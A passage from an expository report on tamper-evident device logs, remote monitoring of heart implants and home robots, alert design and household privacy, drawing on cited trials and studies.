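The program calculates each code from the event and the previous code. Suppose someone at the care agency changes entry 2 to "carer unlocks the front door". The code for entry 2 would then be, say, 61d3 instead of b940. Entry 3 still contains b940, so anyone who recalculates the codes will find the change.

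The forger can repair the chain by putting 61d3 into entry 3 and calculating a new code for that entry too, perhaps e08c. A computer can do this for thousands of entries almost instantly. The whole chain then looks intact, and only someone who already knew that the last code was 25fa could detect the forgery.

Deleting the end of the log is even easier. If the forger deletes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 remains valid because it contains nothing about later entries. The log then appears to stop at 11:06:12, as it would if the hub had lost power.

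Both tricks fail if somebody else holds a recent code. Every hour, the hub could send the daughter's phone a checkpoint with the latest entry's number and code. If her phone received "entry 3, 25fa" at noon, any genuine copy of the log must include an entry 3 with that code. The checkpoint reveals nothing about what happened in the flat, so she could also leave copies with a neighbour or a solicitor. Entries made since the last checkpoint are still unprotected, so the hub should send an extra checkpoint whenever the front door opens or an alarm sounds.

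A digital signature shows who issued a checkpoint. The signer uses a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. This helps if the daughter and the agency later disagree about which code the hub sent. But if the secret key is stored on the hub, a person who controls the hub can sign a false history. An outside service can make this safer by adding its own signature and the time it received the checkpoint.

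Once the recorder overwrites its oldest entries, the first surviving entry contains the code of an entry that no longer exists. A reader cannot tell whether the recorder overwrote the earlier entries as intended or somebody deleted them. Numbered entries and old checkpoints also help here, because they show how much the log once contained and when.

A reader checking one entry in a long chain needs every entry between it and a checkpoint. A Merkle tree avoids this. The program calculates a code for each entry, combines the codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code, the root, remains. A reader can then verify one entry with the root and a few intermediate codes, without seeing the other entries. Nine intermediate codes are enough for a day of 288 insulin decisions. A family could prove to an investigator what the pump decided at 03:00 without handing over the whole day's log.

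Blockchains combine these methods by linking blocks of records with hashes and storing copies on many computers. *Transparent and Tamper-Proof Event Ordering in the Internet of Things Platforms* (Rahman and Saifullah, 2022) adapts a blockchain for small household devices, each of which stores only the recent events that concern it. In a test with 30 devices and ten chains of automated actions running at once, the system put the events in order within 2.5 seconds. It allows an action only after the devices have registered the events that triggered it, and this delay would be too long for an exoskeleton.

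### What cryptography cannot repair

A hash chain preserves whatever the device writes, including mistakes. If disinfectant has damaged a robot's sensors, the chain will preserve their false readings just as it would accurate ones. Someone may also falsify data before it reaches the log. Faraj, Megías and Garcia-Alfaro (2024), in *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things*, point out that attackers can insert or alter data unnoticed as it travels through a network. To detect false readings, an investigator needs a second source, such as another sensor or a witness.

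A chain also cannot reveal an event that the device never recorded. The muscle signals in the exoskeleton test never reached the file, so a chain built from that file would have been intact. If entries are numbered, a gap shows that somebody has removed one, but an entry that was never written leaves no gap. Designers can reduce this problem by using heartbeats and by making the device record a failed sensor as an event.

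A chain also shows the order in which a device wrote its entries, but not whether its clock was right. The ethical black box stores the robot's time separately from its own in case the two differ. The sample log in the box's draft standard includes a wrong time. A user commands the robot to halt at 08:40:27.1, and a later command to run has the same time, although it comes between entries for 08:40:38 and 08:40:40. This is probably a copying error, but in a real case an investigator would have to decide whether to trust the order or the clock.

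Rahman and Saifullah have devices count messages instead of relying on clocks. Each device attaches its counts to the messages it sends, and the receiver uses them to update its own, so the system can work out which event came first even if the clocks disagree. This could show that the motion in the hall came before the unlocking, but not that either happened at 11:06. An outside checkpoint sets the latest time an entry could have been written. If a checkpoint reached the daughter's phone at noon, the entries it covers were written by then.

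A log is hardest to rely on when the manufacturer controls both the device and the log. Rahman and Saifullah protect the log only against the smaller devices and assume that the home's gateway and the cloud service are trustworthy. After an accident, the family may distrust both. A company that runs the cloud service and receives all the checkpoints could rewrite the chain and issue new checkpoints to match.

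Checkpoints held by the family would stop the company from changing the record later. The company could still write false entries, but with hourly checkpoints it would have to do so within an hour of the accident, perhaps before anyone there knew about it. Checkpoints also would not reveal whether the company had designed the device to leave out whatever might embarrass it.

Even an honest manufacturer may not have the data or be able to supply it quickly. The insulin pump maker Medtronic (2018) told a coroner in Victoria, Australia, that its online service, CareLink, held a pump's history only if the user had uploaded it. Users had to log in and start each upload by hand, and not all of them did so regularly. After a user's death, the company could retrieve any uploaded files at the coroner's request, with the necessary consent.

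Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Regulation 28* (2014), a British coroner's report, describes a delay in getting a different kind of record, a manufacturer's information about reported problems. In December 2012, the regulator asked insulin pump manufacturers for details of problems raised about their devices. Medtronic held this information in the United States and could not provide it until May 2013. That month, a woman who used one of its pumps was found dead at home, and the inquest could not establish the cause. She had not reported any concerns about the pump, and the delay does not show that it was at fault.

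A family should try to preserve the data before sending a device back to its manufacturer. They can save whatever the app allows them to export, photograph the device's screens and write down how much its clock differs from a phone's. If the device stores its log only in its own memory, they should ask for an independent engineer to be present when the manufacturer reads it.

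## Do reports to supervisors improve oversight?

After an accident, a family that preserved a device's data may learn what went wrong, but a report that arrives while the device is running could let somebody step in before anyone is hurt. The largest trials of this idea come from cardiology, where clinics have monitored implanted heart devices remotely since the early 2000s. An implantable defibrillator monitors the heart's rhythm and delivers a shock when it detects a dangerous one. A resynchronisation device paces both sides of the heart so that they beat together. Both act without a command for each action, and both send data through a transmitter in the patient's home to the manufacturer's server, where clinic staff can read it.

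### Two trials with opposite results

Hindricks, Taborsky and colleagues (2014), in *Implant-based multiparameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure (IN-TIME)*, randomly divided 664 patients with heart failure who had recently received a defibrillator into two groups. Most of the devices also did resynchronisation. For 333 patients, the devices reported to clinic staff every day. For the other 331, nobody running the trial looked at the data until the trial ended. After a year, 18.9% of the monitored patients had got worse, compared with 27.2% of the others. Ten monitored patients had died, compared with 27 of the others.

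Patients counted as worse if they died, spent a night in hospital with heart failure, had more limiting symptoms, or said they felt much worse. *Implant-based multi-parameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure and a defibrillator* (Geller, Lewalter and colleagues, 2019) breaks the result down by the most serious thing that happened to each patient. The groups differed by 27 patients, and deaths account for 17 of these. This is partly reassuring, because the doctors knew who was being monitored, which could have influenced their ratings of symptoms but hardly the number of deaths. But 37 deaths is a small total, and Biotronik, which made the devices, paid for the trial.

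*Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices* (Morgan, Kitt and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger and longer trial, REM-HF, which followed 1,650 patients at nine English hospitals for a median of 2.8 years. In the monitored group, 42.4% died or had an unplanned admission for heart or circulatory problems, compared with 40.8% in usual care. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk in the two groups over time, was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.18). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a ratio of 0.755, a cut in risk of about a quarter, and the interval excludes a benefit that large.

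A trained nurse or technician at each hospital read the reports, so neglect does not explain why the patients did no better. Together, these staff reviewed 79,325 downloads and acted on 3,534 occasions, or about once for every 22 downloads. They phoned patients, consulted doctors, changed medicines and sent people to clinics.

### What differed

| | IN-TIME | REM-HF |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | Automatic, every day | Weekly downloads by the patient |
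| What staff looked for | Events defined in advance, such as an abnormal rhythm, weak pacing or missing data | Trends across several measurements, with heart-failure alerts switched off |
| Who read them | Doctors at each hospital, and a central unit in Leipzig that sent them reminders | One trained monitor at each hospital |
| Instructions for responding | Left to the doctors | A written handbook |
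| Contact with patients | About 2.1 contacts per patient per year | 1.15 phone calls per patient per year |

*Enhancing Heart Failure Management* (Veres, Kiss and colleagues, 2025) pooled trials of remote monitoring and found no significant difference between daily and less frequent reporting. Infrequent reporting therefore may not explain the English result, even though a weekly report can be six days late and, after a year, only 66% of the patients had sent data in at least three-quarters of the weeks.

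A written procedure does not explain the difference either, since the trial with the handbook failed. According to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*, the IN-TIME doctors had no formal treatment protocol, but they did have a standard telephone interview for contacting patients about reports.

Those phone calls may have mattered more than the data that prompted them. The Leipzig unit forwarded 1,225 observations to the hospitals, and 819 of them were gaps, meaning that a device had sent nothing for more than three days. Hospitals contacted patients about gaps 401 times, but only four gaps led to an extra appointment, while 91 notices of weak pacing led to 26. Each call about a gap still gave a nurse or doctor a reason to ask how the patient was. Veres and colleagues suggest that these interviews, which sometimes revealed worsening symptoms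 or trouble with medicines, may partly explain the benefit.

Morgan and colleagues compared their 5,536 actions with 1,225 "actions" in IN-TIME and thought the two trials had produced similar amounts of activity. But by Geller and colleagues' count, 1,225 is the number of notices the central unit sent, and the hospitals contacted patients 641 times. Allowing for the length of each trial, the IN-TIME patients heard from their clinic nearly twice as often as the English patients got a phone call.

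The two trials do not prove which component worked, because neither tested its components separately and they also differed in their patients, devices and quality of usual care. A future trial could give every clinic the same data and vary only how the clinics respond to it.

### Earlier warnings and later outcomes

The most consistent finding is that reports help staff notice problems sooner. *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society, summarises the main trials. In one, the median time before doctors dealt with a rhythm problem fell from 35.5 days to one day. In another, the time from an event to a clinical decision fell from 22 days to 4.6. Reports can also reveal faults in the device's behaviour. In a third trial, 5.0% of monitored patients received an unnecessary shock over 27 months, compared with 10.4% of the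 others. However, Veres and colleagues pooled four trials and found no clear effect on such shocks.

Earlier alerts help only if they reliably indicate a problem and staff can do something useful in response. Several trials relied on alerts about fluid in the chest, which the device estimates from electrical resistance. This measurement misses many real problems and gives many false alarms. According to *Remote monitoring of chronic heart failure patients*, the monitored group in one trial of such alerts, DOT-HF, had more hospital admissions for heart failure. Prompt alerts based on a poor measurement can therefore be worse for patients than having none.

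Reports can also be useful when they don't improve health. In the MORE-CARE trial of 865 patients, monitoring did not reduce deaths or admissions, but *Updates in heart failure* notes that patients used 38% less healthcare, mainly because they visited the clinic less often.

Pooled results have become more favourable over time. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* combined eight trials with 6,329 patients and found a 10% lower risk of death with monitoring, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Veres and colleagues' later analysis found a 17% lower risk (confidence interval 4% to 28%) but no significant reduction in admissions. Their estimate for deaths uses only seven of the 15 trials that reported deaths, because the others did not publish the figure they needed. They conclude that clinics need standard responses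 to alerts, which is reasonable, although the English trial had standard responses and found no benefit.

### How many alerts need action

Clinics that accept reports from thousands of devices soon have more than they can use. Sane, Jäntti and colleagues (2025), in *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring*, counted all 8,182 transmissions that 3,732 heart devices sent to a Helsinki clinic in 2023, or about 33 per working day. Staff judged 57% of the 2,306 alerts clinically irrelevant, and 89% of the routine scheduled reports required no action. The work took three and a half full-time nurses and half of a specialist doctor's day.

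About 2% of patients (88 people) accounted for 30% of the alerts. A clinic with this pattern can save a lot of work by adjusting a few dozen devices.

Some devices send far more reports than others and so take up more staff time. *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*, a survey of clinics in Australia and New Zealand, cites estimates that a pacemaker or defibrillator takes 0.6 to 1.2 hours of staff time per patient per year, while an implanted monitor that only records the heart's rhythm takes 6.7 to 8.4 hours. *Implantable cardiac monitors* reports that an AI filter removed 42.8% of the recordings staff would otherwise have had to review, cutting the time per patient from about an hour and a half a year to 50 minutes.

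Combining several sensors into one alert also seems to produce fewer useless messages. A system called HeartLogic combines heart sounds, breathing, pulse, activity and chest fluid into a single index and sends an alert when the index crosses a threshold. In *Decongestive treatment adjustments in heart failure patients remotely monitored*, it produced fewer than one alert per patient per year, and 56% of the alerts led to treatment for heart failure. *Evaluation of real-world application of cardiac implantable electronic device-based multi-sensor algorithm* reports that staff changed treatment after only 82 of 197 alerts (42%). In 96 cases, the patient had no symptoms and staff took no action. These figures measure how often staff acted on alerts, not how often patients benefited.

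Alert fatigue is the tendency to answer alerts slowly, or not at all, after too many have proved pointless. The figures from heart clinics measure the conditions that produce it and the hours lost to it, but not how many serious alerts staff missed as a result, which would be the more important number.

People who supervise their own devices have a similar problem but no clinic staff to help them, and a false alarm that would take a nurse a few minutes to handle can frighten them for a week. *From wrist to heart*, a review of wearable heart monitors, cites research linking false smartwatch alerts to a lower sense of physical well-being and less confidence in managing symptoms.

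### Robots in older people's homes

Assistive robots have no trials as large as these, but one project shows in detail what remote supervisors can do with a log. *What is my Robot Doing?* (Vuono, Gonzalez-Jimenez and colleagues, 2021) describes a web-based monitoring and logging system for 13 robots in the homes of older people who lived alone. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) gives fuller results for ten homes in Italy and Spain, covering 132 weeks.

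The robot drove itself around the apartment to find the resident and give reminders or ask questions. Remote staff saw its position on a map, its battery level, its current task and the state of the home's sensors. They could also replay past events at up to 20 times normal speed.

One Italian resident needed an explanation of his robot's actions soon after it arrived. At midnight a microphone wrongly detected a call for help, and the robot searched for him for half an hour but could not reach him because he was asleep behind a closed door. It then got stuck behind a half-closed door and asked aloud for help, which woke him. He cancelled the task and went back to bed, but two hours later the robot woke him again because its battery was nearly empty. In the morning he rang the technical team, who replayed the night's events, explained the cause and later changed the software, and he stayed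 in the study.

A few days later he reported that the robot had stopped in the middle of a room. The log showed that it was working correctly and that he was in its way, since he had been watching it from the middle of its route to the charging station. Staff asked him to move, and the robot returned to the station. Several other residents had the same problem and stopped blocking the robot once they understood the cause.

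Some complaints led staff to discover a bad policy rather than a fault in the robot. The robot asked residents to weigh themselves before breakfast in their pyjamas, but it had no way of knowing whether they had already eaten or dressed. It also asked random questions to test their memory, such as what a fellow passenger had worn on the bus, and residents reported that it had gone mad. Staff saw from the log that the robot was following its instructions, so they simplified the weighing request and dropped the memory questions.

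In each individual failure that Luperto and colleagues describe, the resident noticed the problem first and contacted the staff. The system was therefore much better at explaining problems than at detecting them. During the bad night, the resident was the one who got out of bed, although the robot's position and battery level were available on a web page.

The monitoring system's effect on reliability is hard to isolate because the team also tested and improved the robots before the study, and no group of robots ran without the system. The robots carried out 1,130 of 1,539 planned tasks, failed at 177 and did not perform the other 232, often for good reasons such as an absent resident. The log helped engineers fix several recurring problems, and they handled most issues without a visit.

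Vuono and colleagues conclude that the system increased people's acceptance of the robots when something went wrong. The resident with the bad night did later give the robot top marks for safety, which makes the effect plausible, but again nobody measured how residents would have felt without the explanations. The detailed results also omit four of the 14 participants, including one who dropped out because of a poor internet connection.

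The wider project did include a different kind of comparison. In *Integrating Social Assistive Robots, IoT, Virtual Communities and Smart Objects*, Luperto, Monroy and colleagues (2022) gave half the participants the whole MoveCare system and the other half everything except the robot. People with the robot used the system more but found it slightly less acceptable. This matters for reporting because a good log has to make up for some of the annoyance the machine causes.

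Remote staff sometimes also need someone on site. *Social robot for older adults with cognitive decline* (Figueroa, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2023) describes software the team built to check and repair small talking robots remotely. For their first six-month test, they still chose a woman with Alzheimer's disease who lived in supported housing, partly because care workers there could restart the robot if necessary.

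### Operators in the laboratory

Experiments with trained or instructed operators can answer a question that the home studies leave open, which is whether more information helps a supervisor catch a machine's mistakes. Many of them use a model that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency*. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The model has a matching level of information for each part. Applied to the insulin system from the worked example, the levels might look like this:

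1. *What the machine is doing.* "Delivering 1.8 units per hour to lower glucose."
2. *Why it is doing it.* "Glucose is heading for 138, above the maximum of 120, and your limit on active insulin allows no more than 1.8."
3. *What it expects, and how sure it is.* "Glucose should be back in range within two hours, but the sensor has been unreliable tonight."

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the levels on people directing a group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, a program recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. Participants completed three blocks of eight missions. They saw only the first level of information in one block, the first two levels in another, and all three in another.

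The program's first choice was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block, because of outside information such as the commander's intentions. Accepting every recommendation would have given five right answers, so participants could do better only by noticing which recommendations did not fit what they knew. As the researchers added levels, participants made better decisions and trusted the program more. They took no longer to decide, and neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a heavier workload.

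A systematic review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, found 17 controlled experiments on transparency. Overall, transparency tended to help, generally without adding mental workload. The benefit was most promising when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. Results varied with the task, the type of machine and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

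The participants in these experiments were working at a screen, and in Mercado and colleagues' study the program waited for their decision each time. The results therefore apply best to devices that ask for approval, such as AndroidAPS in its open-loop mode, or to a technician working through a queue of reports. They apply less well to people who aren't watching the device, such as a parent asleep at night.

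### When a good explanation lowers the guard

More information can also make oversight worse. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016), participants supervised a convoy while a program suggested route changes. When they had little other information about their surroundings, seeing the program's reasoning made them less likely to accept its suggestions uncritically. Adding further details that were hard to interpret made them complacent again, and their performance fell.

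*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found more generally that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether or not it was right, when they judged product reviews and answered reasoning questions. Participants in the vehicle experiment had outside information to check the recommendation against, but people who have only the machine's own argument will often find it convincing.

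A report for administrators should include details they can check against what they already know. For example, a daughter who manages her mother's smart lock may accept the explanation "The door unlocked because someone is home." She has a reason to object if she reads "The door unlocked because the hall sensor detected motion, while your mother's phone was at the day centre."

The residents' trust in their robots also didn't match how well the robots worked. Residents gave the highest possible median score for feeling safe while the robot was moving, although the ten robots lost track of their position 455 times. They gave low scores to the robots' spoken conversation, which had annoying delays but failed less than 2% of the time once the robot had found them. The robots' slow, cautious movement probably reassured residents, and the robots did not hit anyone. But an administrator cannot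 judge how well a device works by how much a resident trusts it.

### How households use logs over time

Families have less training than nurses and pay less attention than laboratory participants, and they live with their devices for years. *Evolving Needs in IoT Control and Accountability* (Jakobi, Stevens and colleagues, 2018) describes a study of about two years in which 12 households received smart-home systems and set them up themselves. At first, residents wanted detailed information because they were learning what the system did and whether it worked. Later, they looked for information mainly when something seemed wrong.

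This is sensible, but it is a problem when a device needs regular checks. If the daughter stops opening the hub's activity list, the vacuum could unlock the front door every weekday morning for weeks without anyone noticing, as long as nobody came in and the door locked itself again.

A supervisor's skills will also have faded by the time she needs them, so a detailed log viewer that made sense in the first month may baffle her in an emergency a year later. Designers should assume that she has not seen it for months. A message from a smart lock, for example, could open directly at the relevant event and show the cause, whether the door is locked now, and a button to lock it.

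The study covers a few households that had agreed to join smart-home research, so other households may lose interest sooner. The participants were also managing their own homes. A relative worried about someone else may keep checking for longer, or may find constant checking exhausting.

### Responsibility without authority

In the robot study, Luperto and colleagues could see that a weak internet connection was severely impairing a robot, but they had no control over the connection. Their workarounds did not solve the problem, which led to the study's only withdrawal.

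The English heart trial may have had a milder form of the same difficulty. Its monitors could change medicines only within the limits of their handbook, and they did so 226 times during the trial. More often, they discussed a report with a doctor (1,390 times) or advised the patient to see a general practitioner or attend a clinic (910 times). Both of these steps depended on someone else acting. The trial's figures do not show how often the advice led to a change of treatment, so this dependence on others is only a possible reason for the lack of benefit.

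Care agencies can easily create this problem by adding staff to an alert list. Suppose the hub messages a night worker whenever the mother's front door opens. If the worker has no login for the lock, no key and no permission to leave the building, she can't prevent anything, but she can still be blamed, because the log will show that she received the message at 02:14. Before adding anyone to the list, the agency should work out what that person could do about an alert at that hour.

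Authority over a device also requires time to read its reports. Varma (2023), in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*, observes that heart clinics often handle reports without a clear structure or enough resources. Staff who have to fit this work in between other duties are responsible for alerts they may not have time to open.

### Summaries, exceptions, thresholds and named people

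Designers have four main ways to deal with these failures, and each has a weakness that another can cover.

A summary gathers many events into one scheduled report. It suits slow changes that no single event reveals. For example, it can show that an insulin system has been correcting the clinic's settings in the same direction for a month. In Helsinki, 11% of scheduled reports led to action, but it is easy to schedule too many. *Remote Monitoring*, an account of a clinic in Rovereto, Italy, describes how staff cut scheduled pacemaker reports from four a year to one and stopped them for implanted rhythm recorders, which now send only alerts.

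An exception report arrives only when something is out of the ordinary, which fits the way the households came to use their systems. But silence can mean either that all is well or that the system has failed, as with a recorder that has no heartbeat signal. IN-TIME therefore treated three days of silence as an event. The right interval depends on how fast harm can develop. Three days may be acceptable for a heart monitor in a stable patient, but a parent needs to know within minutes that an insulin system has stopped reporting. The warning has to come from outside the home, because a hub that has lost power cannot send it.

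Thresholds determine which events trigger a message. The Helsinki clinic turned off alerts that staff judged irrelevant, such as reports of an irregular heartbeat in patients who already took medicine to prevent clots. The devices kept storing these events, so staff could still see them in the annual report. When the importance of an alert was unclear, staff arranged another transmission within one to three months, and the same doctor reviewed it. Over the year the alert rate fell by 44%.

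Sane and colleagues checked whether this had harmed any patients. As far as the records showed, none of the 173 monitored patients who died that year died because of a changed alert setting. The hospital's incident reports also recorded no harm from the changes. But there was no comparison group, and the researchers say they need a longer follow-up to be sure. A muted alert is most dangerous when circumstances change, for example if a patient stops taking the medicine that made the alert unnecessary. Each muted alert should therefore have a reason and a review date.

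Home hubs could use the same method. If carers visit the mother three times a day, an alert each time the front door opens would produce more than a thousand messages a year. The daughter could limit alerts to times when no carer is due and keep the other openings in the log. She would have to update the alert settings whenever the agency changed its timetable.

Naming one person to respond to alerts addresses the problem of everyone assuming that somebody else has looked. Watanabe and colleagues recommend that clinics give one designated person responsibility for alerts, with clearly defined duties, and that staff act on high-priority alerts within two business days. They rate the evidence for the two-day limit as expert opinion, their lowest grade. They also recommend that clinics tell patients and families plainly that remote monitoring is not an emergency service. Two days would be far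 too long for an unlocked door or a blocked insulin pump, but families should know what the limit is. Otherwise they may believe that someone is watching all night when staff only check alerts during office hours.

The four designs work best in combination, with the form of the report and the person chosen to suit each event. For the mother's flat, a plan might look like this:

| Event | Report | First responder | What that person can do |
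|---|---|---|---|
| Front door unlocks while nobody is due | Immediate alert, passed to the care manager after five minutes without an answer | Carer on duty | Lock the door remotely or go to the flat |
| Hub silent for 15 minutes | Alert from a server outside the flat | Agency technician | Restart the hub or ask a neighbour to check it |
| Lock battery low | Message on the next working day | Care manager | Order and fit a battery |
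| Heating repeatedly overridden by hand | Monthly summary | Daughter | Change the heating rule |

No trial has compared plans like this one in people's homes, and the heart trials show that a reasonable plan can fail to help. The agency can at least test whether the first steps work. While the mother is at her day centre, someone could unplug the hub without warning the staff and time how long the phone takes to ring.

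## Who else can read the log, and what does the assisted person lose?

A care agency that gets an alert whenever the front door unlocks also learns when the resident goes out. Most device records reveal something about a person. A hall lamp's log can show when somebody got up, and an insulin pump's log can show when somebody ate. Relatives, care staff, technicians and companies may all be able to read these records, while the assisted person may not know the records exist.

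### A day and a half in the flat

Suppose the hub in the mother's flat stores these entries:

| Time | Log entry | What a reader might infer | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 01:40, 03:05 and 04:30 | Bathroom light on for five minutes | She is sleeping badly and may have an infection | She drank tea late in the evening |
| Monday 09:00 | Morning tablets still in the dispenser | She forgot or refused them | The carer gave her tablets from a new box |
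| Monday 09:50 | First movement in the kitchen, two hours later than usual | She is ill | She was reading in bed |
| Monday 14:05 | Front door opened from inside, no carer due | She has a visitor | She took in a parcel |
| Monday 14:30 | Movement in the living room and bedroom at once | The visitor is still there | The robot vacuum is cleaning the bedroom |
| Monday 17:20 | Front door locked from outside, then no movement until Tuesday 10:15 | She spent the night elsewhere | She is in hospital |

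The hub recorded each event for an ordinary reason, such as lighting the mother's way at night or reminding her about her tablets. Together, the entries cover her sleep, health, company and whereabouts. A nurse could use the first row to catch an infection early. The mother might welcome that and still not want her daughter to know about a visitor. A relative who reads the log from another city may also guess wrong about what it means and act on that guess.

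Recording less often only partly protects privacy. In *Personal Data and the Internet of Things*, Pasquier, Eyers and Bacon (2019) note that an electricity meter taking 100 readings a second can sometimes reveal which television channel is on. Even a daily average can indicate whether anyone is home.

A more useful decision record often reveals more about the assisted person. If an entry about the front door adds that the mother's phone was at the day centre, her daughter can see that the unlocking was a mistake, but everyone else with access also learns where the mother was. Records can also leave the household, for example when an administrator posts a trace on a forum without removing passwords and location data.

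A record can also reveal different things as the person gets older. The parents of a seven-year-old with an insulin system enter her meals. At fifteen she may enter her own, and an entry of 40 grams of carbohydrate at half past midnight shows her parents that she was awake and eating.

### Reports on the device and reports on the person

"Your mother let someone in at 14:05" is a report on a person, whereas "The unlock rule ran at 14:05 and the lock confirmed the command" is a report on a device. A technician doesn't need the report on the person. For routine maintenance, the technician can manage with the number of failed commands, the battery levels, the sensors that have stopped responding and the current policy version, none of which shows when the mother did anything.

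The separation fails when something goes wrong. To find out why the door unlocked in an empty flat, somebody has to read the sensor entries, which show people's movements. With an insulin system there is little to separate, because the glucose reading and the dose are both medical facts about the user. Designers can still show only the device report by default and ask readers to give a reason before opening anything more.

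Administrators can also go from checking the device to monitoring the person without changing a setting. A daughter who first used the log to check that the lock worked may, six months later, use it to see what time her mother gets up.

### One person sets up the home and others live in it

Usually one person in a home installs the devices and holds the main account. *Who's In Control?* (Geeng and Roesner, 2019) observed that the more technically skilled residents had access to more functions, knew more about what devices and people in the home were doing, and could restrict what others did. *We Just Use What They Give Us* calls the people who add new functions "pilot users" and the people who live with the results "passenger users". Through an online survey and hour-long interviews, the researchers found that this arrangement was common and that smart homes reflected the values of their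 pilot users.

The mother lives in the flat but does not administer its devices. In interviews for *Control in Context* (Zaidi, Karanika and colleagues, 2026), one participant could see a device's history in the Nest app but not in Google Home. The same participant said that in another app, a wife could not change a routine her spouse had added. Someone in the mother's position may therefore be unable to see what a rule did or to change it.

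Zeng and Roesner (2019), in *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, tested whether better controls would help by building an app with separate roles for administrators, children and guests. The app could limit remote control to people who were at home, or let a restricted user ask for permission on the spot. It also notified residents when a device changed state and, when possible, named the person responsible. Nineteen participants in seven households near Seattle used it for about a month in the winter of 2018–19.

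Most households tried the restrictions for a few days and then returned to the least restrictive setting. Only one group of flatmates kept restrictions, which covered the lights in their own bedrooms, and none of them tried to switch another flatmate's light. Participants mostly said that they trusted each other. They learned little from the notifications that they did not already know, and nobody reported feeling that the notifications reduced their privacy.

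We can infer little about the mother's situation from these results. The participants volunteered, chose their own devices and mostly got on well, and they could often hear or see what the others were doing anyway. Zeng and Roesner deliberately left out abusive households. A daughter in another city learns things from a log that she could not otherwise know, and her mother did not choose the sensors.

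Two cases in the study are more like the flat. One woman's husband had accidentally set up the same devices several times, so she gave him the "child" role, which stopped him from changing any access settings. Another participant's mother-in-law never installed the app and controlled the home through a smart speaker, so she received no notifications. In both cases the less technical person lost control or information, although nobody intended harm.

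During the study, a wrongly configured firewall and database may have exposed the participants' log data and scrambled passwords to strangers. The researchers fixed the problem within 24 hours and told the participants, none of whom withdrew.

### What older adults accept

Older people's attitudes to sharing data vary. In *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026), 80 older adults rated from 1 to 7 their comfort with different uses of seven types of personal data. The data could go to their clinicians or care partners, or the assistant could use it to personalise its help.

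On average, participants were more comfortable with the assistant using the data than with sharing it with care partners or clinicians. Both differences were small, at about a third of a standard deviation for care partners and a sixth for clinicians. The type of data affected their comfort more than the recipient did, and their preferences about recipients varied with the type of data. A single "share my data with family" switch would therefore suit few of them.

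Participants answered the questions about human recipients on the second day and those about the assistant on the third, so some of the gap may come from growing used to the assistant. People may also forget that a company runs it, or that relatives can ask it questions. The finding supports asking about each recipient separately, but it is weak evidence that older people would rather have software watch them.

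Some people feel safer with monitoring and accept the intrusion, while others refuse sensors that could help them, according to *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026). The paper divides privacy into control over personal data, respect for sensitive places such as bedrooms and bathrooms, and the right to refuse, pause or mute a device. The mother might accept a door log but reject a bathroom sensor, or she might accept both if she can switch them off when a friend visits.

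For *A Personalised Formal Verification Framework for Monitoring Activities of Daily Living* (2025), researchers visited each older participant at home before installing anything and asked about daily routines, privacy and the likely effect of sensors. They considered the answers when placing the sensors, collected data for one to three weeks, and then asked whether the sensors had changed how the person behaved. A care agency could ask the same questions before installing sensors and after a period of use.

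### When the administrator is the danger

Passwords and access settings protect a log from outsiders but do little against a partner or relative who already has a valid login. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025), which concerns smartphones, assumes that an abusive partner knows the password to the victim's phone or has registered a fingerprint on it. The victim may suspect that somebody has used the phone but have no evidence of what they did.

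*Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites research on partners who spy through shared accounts, home routers and recording devices. It also cites a study that found over 2,000 products in online shops that people could use to spy on a partner, many of them advertised for that purpose. A partner who can read a home hub's log doesn't need such a product, because the record of doors and lights already shows when someone leaves, returns or has company.

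*Users' Activity Logs* (2026) warns that a violent partner could use the activity history in an ordinary online account for stalking. It recommends a second layer of security for sensitive records such as location, and messages telling users that sharing their password also shares this history. A second password would help a woman whose partner knows only the first, but not one whose partner set up the account and receives the security codes.

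The log can also help the victim. Zeng and Roesner cite research on abusers who controlled a home's devices remotely and pretended the devices were acting automatically. If the heating goes off every night, a log that distinguishes automated rules from remote commands can show that a person turned it off. This helps only if the victim can read the log and the abuser can't delete it. In a home with one owner account, usually only the abuser can read or delete it.

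### A home that has to decide whom to tell

Sometimes the device must choose who receives a report. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre have worked on a method for such choices. In *Building Jiminy Cricket* (2019), they imagine a home with internal cameras that detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room. The home can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert both the parents and the police.

The family, the manufacturer and the law each supply norms, which are rules about what should happen. From these norms and its own observations, the home builds five arguments:

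| Argument | Source | Content | Values behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Parents | Tell the parents, who will deal with it, and leave out the police | Health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | Law | Smoking marijuana is illegal for a minor, so call the police | Health, legality |
| C | Manufacturer | Do not report customers to the police unless the law requires it | Good to consumers, privacy |
| D | Teenager | Smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal | None |
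| E | The home's observations | The smoking is recreational | None |

The home then reaches a decision in three steps:

1. It identifies the conflicts. B conflicts with both A and C. D attacks B by denying that the law applies, and E attacks D by denying its factual assumption.
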